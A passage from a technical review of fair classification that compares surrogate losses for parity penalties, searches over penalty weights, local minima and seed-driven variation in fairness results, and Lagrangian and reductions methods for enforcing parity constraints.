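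The linear penalty did worst on CelebA, where a randomly initialised image network had to predict whether a celebrity was smiling. It degenerated almost immediately, with log-likelihoods 1,000 times worse than those of the other surrogates. The damage was smaller for a network pretrained on CelebA and then trained on another set of faces, and for the language model BERT on Yelp reviews. Bendekgey and Sudderth suspect that pretraining protects the features, but they also froze two layers of the face network and gave BERT an initial learning rate 500 times smaller, which could also explain the difference. They used a single train-test split and reported no error bars for the deep networks, but a thousandfold difference is too large to attribute to an unlucky split.

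### Three replacements and their costs

Bendekgey and Sudderth proposed three surrogates that resist degeneracy. The log-sigmoid difference uses log(1 + e^z) for unqualified people and −log(1 + e^(−z)) for qualified ones. Both have the form of the logistic loss, so the penalty only changes how much each training case counts. If p_a and p_b are the groups' shares of the data, the weights are:

| | Qualified | Unqualified |
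|---|---|---|
| Group a | 1 − λ/p_a | 1 + λ/p_a |
| Group b | 1 + λ/p_b | 1 − λ/p_b |

If λ is at most the smaller group's share of the data, no weight is negative, and a linear model's objective stays convex and bounded. For a group that makes up 5% of the data, the limit is λ = 0.05. Larger values can in theory cause degeneracy, though it never appeared in the experiments. However, this surrogate gives no firm guarantee about the true gap.

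With suitable scaling, the log-sigmoid sum is an upper bound on the acceptance gap G. It replaces both shares with log-sigmoid terms in the identity G = (share of a accepted) + (share of b rejected) − 1, which Wu and colleagues used in the conference version of *Fairness-aware Classification* (2019). Neither term can be negative, so the objective cannot fall without limit. Bendekgey and Sudderth use only this upper bound and vary λ, which avoids the conflict that Wu and colleagues created by adding a lower bound. The log-likelihood was worse, probably because this surrogate also penalises confident scores that are correct.

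The ordinary sigmoid is flat at both ends and cannot degenerate either. But it is not convex, and its accuracy on images and text was slightly lower, which they attribute to additional local minima. For the tabular data, they started each run from the solution for the previous λ, so the curves do not show what a user would get by training once from scratch.

For the 40 people in the example, the four surrogates lead to these probabilities:

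| Surrogate | λ = 0 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.10 | λ = 0.12 | λ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 | no minimum |
| Log-sigmoid difference | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The same λ doesn't penalize the gap equally strongly in every row, so the table doesn't rank the methods. It does show that the last three methods respond gradually to λ where the linear surrogate has no solution.

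Smoothness matters too. The ReLU has the same slopes at both ends as the log-sigmoid, but only the ReLU degenerated in the experiments, and optimisation took about ten times as long to converge with surrogates that had kinks.

### Searching for the weight

If a small λ leaves group a ahead and a large one puts group b ahead, some value in between might equalise the rates. SearchFair, an algorithm that Lohaus and colleagues proposed in 2020, looks for this value by repeated halving. It minimises

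L + λ·R + βΩ,

where R is a convex surrogate that keeps its sign and Ω is the squared size of the parameters. It trains at λ = 0 and λ = 1 and checks that the true gaps have opposite signs. Then it trains at the midpoint, keeps the half in which the sign changes, and repeats this ten times. SearchFair thus measures the true gap directly and needs the surrogate only to move the classifier in the right direction.

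The method relies on a theorem that the true gap changes continuously with λ, so if the gap is positive at one λ and negative at another, it must be zero somewhere between them. The theorem requires, among other things, that R is bounded, that almost nobody has a score of exactly zero, and that the objective is strongly convex. Strong convexity with constant m means that moving a distance d from the minimum raises the objective by at least md²/2.

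A short argument shows why this is needed. Let f₁ and f₂ be the best classifiers at λ₁ and λ₂, a distance d apart. Applying the definition at both weights and adding the results gives

m·d² ≤ (λ₁ − λ₂)(R(f₂) − R(f₁)).

If R always lies between −B and B, then d ≤ √(2B·|λ₁ − λ₂|/m). A small change in λ therefore moves the classifier only a short way and, since hardly anyone is exactly at the threshold, changes few decisions. Without strong convexity, the objective may have two separate minima, and which one is lower can change as λ increases. The gap can then jump from positive to negative without passing through zero.

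The gap can be continuous and still change quickly. The size regulariser provides the strong convexity, with m at least 2β, and Lohaus and colleagues chose β between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻². After ten halvings, the remaining interval of λ is about 0.001 wide. The bound on d is then 0.31√B at β = 10⁻², but at β = 10⁻⁶ it is 31√B, which guarantees very little. In a finite dataset, the acceptance rates also change in steps, so the search may find a sign change but no exact zero.

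Bendekgey and Sudderth object that there may be no penalty weight at which the gap is zero. With the linear surrogate on Adult, degeneracy set in before the gap closed on the training data. They also note that the continuity theorem does not cover neural networks. The Adult result counts more against the claim that any convex surrogate will do than against SearchFair as Lohaus and colleagues tested it. Their version used a hinge bound built as a sum, which cannot fall without limit, and their existence result explicitly assumes two weights with gaps of opposite sign.

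In the tests by Lohaus and colleagues, SearchFair brought the gap close to zero on all six datasets. On the Adult dataset, it did so by giving almost everyone the same answer, which solves the problem as stated but has no practical use. Bendekgey and Sudderth later compared SearchFair with deep networks on face images, where its restriction to kernel models made it much less accurate.

### Tightening the tolerance can reverse a decision twice

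The inequality above also implies that R never rises as λ increases, but it doesn't imply anything similar about the true gap or any one person's decision. In the example of the twenty people, at least one person's decision changes and later changes back as the tolerance tightens, even if an exact search finds the classifier with the fewest errors.

| Tolerance | Best change to the error-free decisions | Errors | Gap |
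|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | none | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 to just under 0.40 | reject A2, or accept B3 | 3 | 0.1 |
| under 0.10 | reject A1, or accept B1 | 4 | 0 |

If the search breaks the tie in the middle row by rejecting A2, the three qualified people in that cell are accepted at a tolerance of 0.40, rejected at 0.20 and accepted again at zero. If it accepts B3 instead, the three unqualified people in that cell are rejected at 0.40, accepted at 0.20 and rejected again at zero. Every way of breaking the ties produces a reversal like these.

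Nachum and Jiang (2019), in *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions*, proposed that a method should be slack-consistent, meaning that each person's predicted probability moves in only one direction as the tolerance changes. They trained linear models with a single parity constraint on the Adult, COMPAS and Communities datasets. In most cases, even a group's average prediction went up and down as the tolerance changed. For women in Adult, the average score sometimes fell while the acceptance rate rose.

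Some of these reversals could come from minibatch noise or from the hinge surrogate. Nachum and Jiang therefore also constructed an example in which an exhaustive search sets a separate threshold for each group. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. In group a, 60% of those scoring below 0.5 are qualified, along with everyone above 0.75 but nobody between 0.5 and 0.75. In group b, the qualified are exactly those scoring between 0.25 and 0.75.

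At zero tolerance, the best rule accepts 75% of each group. As the tolerance grows to 0.25, group a's rate rises to 100%. It stays there until the tolerance reaches 0.35, drops abruptly to 40%, and then declines to 25% at a tolerance of 0.5. Group b's rate stays at 75% throughout. Two companies with tolerances of 0.34 and 0.36 would treat most of group a differently even if both found the best rule, so a better optimiser cannot remove the jump.

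Nachum and Jiang prove that slack-consistency is possible if the scores are the true probabilities given both features and group, and if the thresholds can be randomized. They concede that these conditions rarely hold in practice.

### A fixed weight or a stated limit

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should stop using fixed penalty weights for requirements that a model has to meet, partly because the right weight may not exist. In their example, the goal is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. The solution is the point where sin x = ε. The penalised objective cos x + c·sin x curves downwards everywhere, so its minimum is always at an end of the range. Below c = 1 the minimum is at x = π/2, which violates the limit, and above c = 1 it is at x = 0, where cos x is larger than the limit requires.

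The example with twenty people shows the same behaviour. If the objective is the number of errors plus λ|G|, its values for the three rows of the tolerance table are 0.4λ, 3 + 0.1λ and 4. All three are equal at λ = 10. Below that, the error-free classifier has the lowest value, and above it the classifier with four errors does. The best choice for a tolerance of 0.20 has three errors, but a search over λ would find it only at λ = 10, where it ties with the other two. If the gap is squared, the values become 0.16λ, 3 + 0.01λ and 4, and the classifier with three errors is best for every λ between 20 and 100. The failure therefore depends on the form of the penalty as well as on the penalty being fixed. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical methods that penalise the violation of a constraint, and penalising the squared gap is one of these methods when the target is exact parity.

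Their second argument concerns the effort of tuning. On 400 artificial points, they required a linear classifier's average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. None of the 20 penalty weights they tried came close to this target. The average was 54% at a weight of 1 and 75% at the next value, 2.15. When they instead adjusted the weight automatically during training, 15 of 20 step sizes for the adjustment reached 70%. Accuracy was then 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came nearest the target. They acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have succeeded. The experiment shows that the outcome can depend sharply on a fixed weight, but it does not rule out a suitable one.

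A search over λ is often practical for a single parity constraint, and it shows the whole trade-off between accuracy and the gap. But each extra constraint multiplies the size of a grid search, and every trial is a full training run. For CelebA, Bendekgey and Sudderth trained 21 models for each surrogate, which took about 30 hours on a graphics processor.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit makes developers more accountable. Anyone can check whether a model meets it, whereas lowering λ relaxes the requirement in a way that can pass for routine tuning. This seems to be their strongest argument where a law or a contract sets the limit. They accept that a penalty may describe the problem better if parity is only one preference among several, that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that meeting a limit on the training data does not ensure meeting it on new cases.

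A tolerance is informative only if it limits the right quantity. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) adds a final layer to a neural network that replaces each batch of outputs with the closest batch that meets an explicit tolerance. This removes λ from training, and the paper proves that, for suitable measures of closeness, the layer cannot cause exploding gradients. But the layer limits the difference in mean outputs between groups, because limits on yes-or-no decisions would make the problem non-convex. The twenty people had equal mean probabilities in both groups, so they would have met even a tolerance of zero despite a gap of 0.4 in acceptance rates.

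## Starting points, random seeds and rival solutions

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different classifiers for two reasons. First, the objective may have several local minima, points that no small step can improve, and the starting point then determines which one a run reaches. Second, very different classifiers may meet the parity requirement equally well, with no difference in the objective to separate them. A better optimiser can escape a poor local minimum but doesn't solve the second problem.

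The final value of the objective helps to tell which has happened. If one run ends at a clearly higher value than another, the run with the higher value is stuck in a worse minimum. If two runs end at the same value but their classifiers accept different people, the classifiers are rival solutions.

### How a parity term creates local minima

The difference between two convex functions can be non-convex, because subtracting a function turns it upside down. For example, t² and 2|t| are both convex, but t² − 2|t| has a hump at 0 and minima at −1 and 1. G_φ is a difference of this kind for every convex φ, and it is guaranteed to be convex only when φ is linear. As Bendekgey and Sudderth point out, the whole problem is therefore usually non-convex even if the predictive loss is convex.

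A sigmoid bends upwards below zero and downwards above it, so it can cause trouble within a single group. Take the twenty people, give each cell its own score, and minimise L + λG_φ with λ = 0.55. After multiplying by 20, each qualified member of group a contributes

log(1 + e^(−z)) + 1.1·φ(z).

The loss pushes the score z up, and the parity term pushes it down. The table gives the sum at several scores.

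| Score z | −1 | −0.39 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness 1 | 1.61 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Steepness 5 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.49 | 1.23 | 1.11 |

Steepness 1 gives a single minimum, near z = 2.3. Steepness 5 gives a minimum at −0.39, where the classifier rejects the person, followed by a hump near 0.5 and a long slope down towards 1.10. Gradient descent ends in rejection if it starts from a score of 0.4 and in acceptance if it starts from 0.6.

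The ordinary sigmoid is safe here because the sum is convex when written in terms of the probability p, as −log p + 1.1p. Convexity in p no longer guarantees safety when people share weights, as they do in any normal linear model. Suppose two qualified members of group a have feature values 1 and −5, so a single weight w gives them scores of w and −5w. If the factor on the parity term is 10 instead of 1.1, their joint contribution has two minima. Near w = 0.35 the classifier accepts the first person and rejects the second, with a value of 9.8. Near w = −2.2 it does the opposite, with a value of 13.3.

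### The prejudice remover

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, gave an early report of this problem. Their parity term is the mutual information between the predicted class and the group, which measures how much knowing a person's group reduces the uncertainty about the prediction. It is zero only when the two are independent. For two groups of equal size and a small G_φ, it is roughly

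G_φ² / (8m(1 − m)),

where m is the mean predicted probability over everyone. The prejudice remover therefore acts much like a penalty on G_φ². It can't cause degeneracy, because mutual information is never negative. It is also convex in the two groups' mean probabilities, but not in the weights of the logistic regression that produces them.

Kamishima and colleagues trained an ordinary logistic regression on each group separately, then minimised the full objective from those weights instead of random ones. On 16,281 records from Adult, raising the penalty weight from 0 to 5, 15 and 30 reduced the gap as intended, from 0.189 to 0.143, 0.050 and 0.010. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 76.9%, close to that of a classifier that rejects everyone.

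On 20,000 artificial cases, the results of Kamishima and colleagues' method became unstable at penalty weights above 200. They attributed this to "many local minima" and wrote that the method is occasionally trapped by them. This is plausible, but they did not report runs from different starting points, which would have tested it.

The weights printed for a penalty of 150 suggest that rival solutions also played a part. In the artificial data, each person has a random value e from a standard normal distribution. The first feature is e, and the second is e + 1 in one group and e − 1 in the other. People are qualified if the two features add up to at least zero, which means e ≥ −0.5 in one group and e ≥ 0.5 in the other. With the printed weights, the scores are about 2.0e − 0.5 and 2.3e − 0.6, so the classifier accepts the 40% of each group with e above roughly 0.25.

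However, every common threshold between −0.5 and 0.5 gives equal acceptance rates and the same error rate, 19%. Swapping the groups and reversing every sign also leaves the task unchanged. A threshold near −0.25 would therefore reach practically the same value of the objective as one near 0.25, but it would accept 60% of each group instead of 40%. The two classifiers would disagree about a fifth of the people.

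In a later version, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, computed the mutual information from yes-or-no decisions instead of probabilities. This removed the surrogate gap, which made the classifier much fairer. The new term has no useful gradient, so they used Powell's method, a local search that moves along one direction at a time without derivatives. Its result can still depend on where it starts.

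### Two answers for twenty people

In the twenty-person example, rejecting A1 and accepting B1 are the two ways to reach parity with four errors. The first accepts 30% of each group (6 people in total) and the second accepts 70% (14 people). The two solutions differ on eight of the twenty people.

A single changed label breaks the tie:

| Change in the data | Errors if A1 is rejected | Errors if B1 is accepted | Decisions without a parity requirement |
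|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | accept A1, reject B1 |
| One person in A1 becomes unqualified | 3 | 5 | accept A1, reject B1 |
| One person in B1 becomes qualified | 5 | 3 | accept A1, reject B1 |

Without the parity requirement, neither change affects any decision, because most people in A1 are still qualified and most in B1 are still unqualified. With the requirement, the choice between the two labels determines the outcome for eight people, even if an exhaustive search finds the best classifier each time. When the labels are unchanged, something irrelevant, such as the order of the training cases, has to break the tie.

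Emily Black and colleagues call this kind of situation model multiplicity in a 2022 paper quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The term means that several models are equally accurate but differ in individual predictions or in overall properties such as fairness. Neural networks have so many parameters that multiplicity also arises without a parity requirement.

### Data order, initial weights and rounding

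A seed normally controls both a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) changed only the initial weights between runs in one setting and only the data order in another. They trained a small neural network on two Folktables tasks and on CelebA, always with the same split into training and test data. Each setting had 50 runs of 300 epochs, or passes through the training data.

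The main fairness measure was average odds, the mean of the differences between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates. On the income task, the epoch-by-epoch values of this measure had an average correlation of 0.94 between runs with the same data order but different initial weights, and 0.04 between runs with the same initial weights but different data orders. For demographic parity, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.03. Results at the last epoch also varied much less across runs when the data order was fixed.

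These networks were unstable even without a fairness term. The variation persisted when Ganesh and colleagues tried three mitigation methods. They trace it to small subgroups. High-earning women were the rarest subgroup in the income data, and the share whose predictions changed late in training was almost twice that of any other subgroup.

Fixing the seed does not remove all the randomness. For *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), Qian, Pham and colleagues trained image classifiers 16 times each with the same seed, data order and initial weights. The results still differed because of the software. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and training can amplify these tiny differences. In the most extreme case, the parity gap ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%.

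That range is the largest among 27 techniques, and it comes from a penalty designed for equalised odds, a form of separation, rather than for demographic parity. A comparison with the unconstrained model is more useful. On CelebA, the gap in true-positive rates ranged from 22.6% to 24.7% for the unconstrained model and from 19.6% to 24.3% with the FairALM method, so the range more than doubled.

Across all techniques and measures, 103 of 154 comparisons showed less bias after mitigation, and 36 of those 103 also showed significantly more variation than the unconstrained baseline. Of all 154 comparisons, 53 showed significantly more variation, according to a poster by Qian (2022). These counts probably overstate the problem, because Qian and colleagues normalised the values before the test to remove the effect of the average, apparently by dividing by it. If so, a method that halved the gap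 but left its spread in percentage points unchanged would count as more variable.

### How much of the spread comes from training

A measured gap can also vary because the test set contains few members of one group. Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, trained models on hospital notes with 1,000 pairs of seeds, one for the data order and one for the initial weights. The models were trained without any fairness term to predict death in hospital and 25 medical conditions. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

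In Amir and colleagues' study, seeds whose overall AUC was within 0.01 of the best often produced very different results for particular groups. But the test set for predicting death contained only 49 Asian and 84 Hispanic patients. When the researchers cut every group down to the size of the smallest, results for the majority groups varied about as much as those for the minority groups. Much of the apparent instability was therefore due to small samples and would have appeared with or without a parity requirement.

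Fairness results can vary between seeds by more than small samples explain. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six speech-recognition models that differed only in the seed. For Black speakers, the group with the worst results, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the uncertainty interval computed by resampling the test recordings of a single run. These models were trained without a parity constraint. *Your fairness may vary* (2021), a paper on detecting toxic comments, also found large differences between unconstrained models. Depending on the seed, one language model's equalised-odds gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, while its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80.

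Other experiments found little variation. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), seeds mattered much less than the choice of method on every dataset except Communities and Crime, which has only 400 test cases. The unconstrained model's parity gap on Adult was 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Tuning the decision threshold on validation data raised the gap to 0.40 and its standard deviation to 0.03, so the choice of threshold can also add variation. *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021) trained a mitigated network with five seeds on one split and found a standard deviation of 0.006 in its parity measure, but it gives no matching figure for the unconstrained network.

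The practical importance of variation between seeds depends on its size relative to the improvement. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examined models that predict whether students will answer a question correctly. Over three seeds, the unconstrained models' unfairness score varied by at most 0.0006 on one dataset, a tenth or less of the reported effects. On another, it varied by up to 0.005, at least as much as the effect of mitigation, so a single run on that dataset could not have shown whether mitigation worked.

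### Whether the parity requirement adds to it

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) allows a direct comparison, but it used only three seeds, and changing the seed apparently changed the data split as well. The models were logistic regressions trained on deliberately distorted inputs and tested on similar distortions. The table gives gaps in percentage points. Equal opportunity usually means equal acceptance rates among qualified people.

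| Measure | Training | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | unconstrained | 19.3 | 19.7 | 18.5 |
| Parity gap | constrained | 8.6 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | unconstrained | +14.2 | +21.1 | +12.9 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | constrained | −6.5 | +3.1 | −4.8 |

The constraint halved the parity gap but barely changed its range, which was 1.3 points compared with 1.2 without it. The range of the equal-opportunity gap rose only from 8.2 to 9.5 points, but the favoured group now depends on the seed, mainly because the average gap is close to zero. How much instability the constraint seems to add therefore depends on whether a user reports which group is ahead or the size of the spread.

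The clearest evidence that training for parity increases variation between runs is the Bank Marketing experiment by Yao and colleagues, in which every parity term made the spread at least ten times as large. FairALM also had a wider range on CelebA. Training for parity can therefore add a lot of variation, but it doesn't always, and much of the instability in the literature comes from models trained without a parity requirement.

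Variation between runs can also change which method looks best. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that choose among five training methods, including one without mitigation. Pairs of audits that differed only in their seed recommended different methods 53.8% of the time. The seed also determined which rows the audit sampled, and the logistic regression's starting point was fixed, so this figure does not measure the optimiser's instability. Many of the changes were probably between methods that performed almost equally well. The unconstrained model also varied considerably. Between two runs, its accuracy typically fell 5.6 points further for the hardest-hit subgroup than for the population, compared with 7.6 points for a method that adjusts each group's threshold.

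### Warm starts and gradual penalties

A warm start begins parity training from an existing solution, usually the unconstrained classifier. If the predictive loss is strictly convex, that starting point is the same for every seed, but training can then reach the same poor minimum every time. In the example with steepness 5, an unconstrained classifier might score a qualified member of group a at 5. The slope of the parity term is nearly zero there, so training leaves the person accepted, even though rejecting them would lower the objective from 1.11 to 1.04.

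Fixing the starting point helps even less with neural networks. In Ganesh and colleagues' experiments, runs with identical initial weights had almost unrelated fairness scores because the order of the data still differed.

With warm starts, the penalty weight λ is raised in small steps and each run starts from the previous solution. Bendekgey and Sudderth recommend increasing λ while watching the true gap, until the gap is within the tolerance. This gives smooth curves and takes little compute, but the result can depend on whether λ is raised or lowered. In the example, a path that starts at λ = 0 with a score of 5 keeps the person accepted at any reasonable λ, while a path that starts at a large λ with the person rejected keeps them rejected until λ falls to about 0.2. Running the path in both directions is a simple test for several minima. If the decisions differ at the same λ, at least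 one path has not found the best solution.

### Convex problems

With a strictly convex objective, the seed affects the result only if the optimiser stops early, and *Fairness Theatre* (2026) shows that this effect can be small. The study used 20 seeds to run a mitigation procedure, based on logistic regression, on about 42,000 student records. For residency, the procedure changed 706 predictions in every run. For age, it changed 86 in 19 runs and 87 in the other. Because the procedure adjusts predictions after training, the result is stronger evidence that convex fitting is stable across seeds than that training with convex parity constraints is.

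A convex problem can also have a unique solution that avoids choosing between the rival solutions. When the ordinary sigmoid is used to equalise the groups' mean probabilities in the twenty-person example, the problem is convex in those probabilities, and its unique solution treats A1 and B1 symmetrically. The result is reproducible, but only because nobody's decision changes.

Convex-concave programming handles an objective that is one convex function minus another. It replaces the subtracted function with a straight line that touches it at the current solution, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats. For t² − 2|t|, starting at 0.5 replaces 2|t| with 2t and leads to t = 1, while starting at −0.5 leads to t = −1. Each step has a definite answer, but the procedure finds only a local optimum, as Bendekgey and Sudderth note.

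### Controlling the order of the data

Fixing the data order makes a neural network's results more reproducible, but the order chosen is still arbitrary. Ganesh and colleagues instead chose the order deliberately. They gave trained networks one more epoch, in which the last batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. The remaining cases came first, so the epoch still used the whole dataset. This reduced the average-odds gap about as well as established mitigation methods, with little effect on overall performance.

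The balanced ending worked because the most recent batches strongly influence a network's decisions. For the same reason, an order that ended with three low-earning women for every high-earning one made the gap much worse, even in networks trained with a mitigation method. Whoever controls the data order in the last epoch can therefore move the measured gap in either direction without changing the data or the objective. The experiment targeted average odds, so it does not establish that a balanced ending would equalise acceptance rates.

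Qian and colleagues suggest another use of the variation, which is to train several times and keep the fairest model. Amir and colleagues tried something similar by choosing seeds partly for their results across groups on validation data. For most tasks, those results had little or no correlation with test results, so the chosen seeds had mostly just been lucky on the validation data. Selection may work better with larger groups, where the measurements are less noisy.

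None of these methods gives a reason to prefer one rival solution over the other. Choosing between them requires another criterion, which somebody has to state before training. If an employer has room for only six of the twenty applicants, only the solution that rejects A1 fits. A lender that would rather make a few bad loans than turn away qualified people should accept B1.

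## Enforcing a hard constraint with multipliers

Constrained training adjusts the penalty weight λ during the run instead of fixing it in advance. It raises λ while the gap in acceptance rates exceeds the tolerance ε and lowers it when the gap is smaller. A weight adjusted this way is a Lagrange multiplier. The user no longer has to search for λ by hand, but the classifier and the multiplier now respond to each other and may never converge.

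### The update rules

Let V(θ) = |G(θ)| − ε be the violation, which is positive when the gap is too large. The Lagrangian is

L(θ) + λ·V(θ), with λ ≥ 0,

and each training step makes two changes:

θ ← θ − η·(gradient of L + λV with respect to θ)

λ ← max(0, λ + κ·V(θ)).

Here η and κ are step sizes. The θ update is ordinary gradient descent on a penalised loss, with a surrogate in place of the gap. The λ update adds a multiple of the current violation, and the maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward a gap.

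This is a game between two players. One chooses θ to make the Lagrangian small, and the other chooses λ to make it large. A saddle point is a pair (θ*, λ*) at which neither player gains by changing their own choice alone. The violation can't be positive there, because raising λ would then increase the Lagrangian. If the violation is negative, λ* must be zero. In both cases λ*·V(θ*) = 0, so for any other classifier θ within the tolerance,

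L(θ*) ≤ L(θ) + λ*·V(θ) ≤ L(θ).

A saddle point therefore gives the best classifier that meets the constraint. If the loss and the constraint are convex, a saddle point exists under general conditions. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) shows that there may be no saddle point for non-convex models such as neural networks. Training then has no saddle point to converge to and can oscillate between different solutions.

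### Circling a solution that exists

Updates can fail even when there is a saddle point. Take a single parameter θ, no loss, and the constraint θ = 0. The Lagrangian is λθ, and λ may take either sign because the constraint is an equality. The solution is θ = λ = 0. With both step sizes at 0.1 and both updates computed from the old values,

θ ← θ − 0.1λ and λ ← λ + 0.1θ.

The squares of the new values sum to 1.01(θ² + λ²), so every step moves the pair about half a percent further from the solution. A run that starts at distance 1 is at distance 1.64 after 100 steps.

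With steps of 0.01, the pair takes 1,000 steps to travel about as far and ends 1.05 from the solution. If the update of λ uses the new θ instead of the old one, the pair circles without drifting outwards, but it still doesn't converge. Averaging the positions works better. The mean of the 100 positions in the original run is only 0.26 from the solution, and smaller steps and longer runs bring it closer. A user can therefore average the parameters when the problem is convex. With neural networks, averaging two good sets of parameters may produce a bad classifier, so the methods below average decisions instead.

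### Jumping between two classifiers

The example with twenty people shows what happens without a saddle point. Let the loss be the error rate and ε = 0.05, and suppose an exact search finds the best classifier for each λ.

| Classifier | Error | Gap | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0 | 0.4 | 0.35λ |
| Three errors | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.15 + 0.05λ |
| Parity (four errors) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 − 0.05λ |

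As with a fixed penalty, the best choice switches from the error-free classifier to the parity classifier at a single weight, here λ = 0.5. None of the three classifiers has a gap of exactly 0.05, so λ changes at every step. It rises by 0.35κ when the error-free classifier is in use and falls by 0.05κ when the parity classifier is. One rise offsets seven falls, so in the long run the error-free classifier is used in one step out of eight. Stopping the run at an arbitrary step therefore gives a one-in-eight chance of ending with a classifier that has a gap of 0.4.

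A random mixture solves the problem. Choosing the error-free classifier with probability 1/8 and the parity classifier otherwise gives an expected gap of 0.05 and an expected error of 0.175, compared with an error of 0.20 for the best single classifier within the tolerance. This mixture and λ = 0.5 form a saddle point.

### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turned this idea into an algorithm that works with any learner that accepts case weights. It repeats four steps:

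1. Set the multipliers, whose sum may not exceed a limit B. There is one for each direction in which a group's acceptance rate can differ from the overall rate.
2. Train a classifier in which the cost of accepting someone depends on their group. For two groups of equal size, accepting a member of group a costs an extra 2λ and accepting a member of b costs 2λ less, where an ordinary error costs 1 and λ is the multiplier on the signed gap G.
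3. Measure the acceptance rates. Increase the multipliers of violated constraints relative to the others, by a factor that grows exponentially with the violation.
4. Average all the classifiers and multipliers so far. Stop when neither player could improve on its average by more than a small amount ν.

The result is a randomised classifier, which picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the algorithm finishes within 16B²·ln(2k + 1)/ν² rounds for k groups. For two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, that is about 26 million rounds, and the constraint violation can still exceed the allowed limit by about 0.10, not counting sampling error. A larger B tightens this bound but requires more rounds. These are worst-case figures, and the algorithm stops as soon as its own check succeeds. The proof assumes that step 2 always finds the best classifier,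 which can't be guaranteed for a neural network.

The user's bound limits each group's distance from the overall acceptance rate, so it is not quite the same as the tolerance ε. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of descriptions of bias mitigation methods, warns that the difference between two groups can be up to twice the bound. The factor is exactly two for groups of equal size and 1.5 on Adult, where women make up a third of the records.

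With the signed gap, once λ is just above 0.5, rejecting any qualified member of a or accepting any unqualified member of b lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error. The best response therefore jumps from a gap of 0.4 to a gap of −1, where the classifier rejects all of a and accepts all of b. Mixing the classifiers from before and after the jump in proportions of 3/4 and 1/4 gives a gap of 0.05 and an error of 0.175. These are the averages that the guarantee covers, and they are the same as for the mixture of the error-free and parity classifiers. But chance now decides the outcome for fourteen of the twenty people instead of four, and two independent applications of the mixture differ on 5.25 people on average instead of 0.875.

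In experiments on Adult, COMPAS, the Dutch census and law school data, the method matched or beat methods that reweight the data, relabel it or adjust a trained classifier. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a grid of multipliers that yields one deterministic classifier. It sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps on the training data, but its test results were very close to the mixture's. The grid has one dimension with two groups, but it has three with four groups, which they consider too computationally demanding. The grid needs less storage, as *FIFA* (2022) points out, because the mixture needs every intermediate model at prediction time.

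### True rates for λ, surrogates for the model

Updating θ requires a gradient, but updating λ requires only the value of the violation. Cotter and colleagues therefore use a surrogate for the acceptance rates when updating θ and the true rates when updating λ. They call this the proxy-Lagrangian.

With an ordinary sigmoid, the twenty people had equal mean probabilities and a true gap of 0.4. A multiplier that follows the surrogate would stop rising at that point. A multiplier on the true condition G ≤ ε keeps rising and pushes the surrogate below zero until some decisions change. (In this example, fourteen people change sides together at λ = 1, so the gap still jumps.)

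The two players now optimise different quantities, so an equilibrium in the usual sense is much harder to compute. Cotter and colleagues settle for a weaker one. For θ, no single fixed choice may do noticeably better than the sequence of choices made. For λ the condition is stricter, and no rule of the form "replace this choice with that one wherever it occurred" may do noticeably better. They prove that a mixture of the classifiers from such a run nearly meets the true constraints on average. Its loss is close to that of the best classifier that meets the surrogate constraints, though fewer classifiers may meet these than meet the true ones. The general proof assumes a minimiser that always comes within a fixed error of the lowest value, and a larger error loosens the guarantee. Their experiments use gradient descent, which isn't guaranteed to come that close for a neural network.

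A linear programme then reduces the number of classifiers in the mixture. It uses the measured error and violations of all T classifiers from the run to find the probabilities that minimise the average error while keeping the average violations within bounds. An optimal solution lies at a corner of the feasible region, where at least T conditions hold exactly. One is that the probabilities sum to 1, and at most m are limits on the violations, so at least T − m − 1 probabilities must be zero and at most m + 1 classifiers remain. For a single parity gap with ε above zero, the gap can reach only one limit of the tolerance at a time, so two classifiers are enough.

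The COMPAS experiment shows the effect of each choice. The model was a small neural network. For each of four groups, the constraint limited how far the rate of correctly predicted reoffending could rise above the overall rate. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the violation is the worst group's excess over the limit.

| Method | Classifier used | Training violation | Test violation | Test error |
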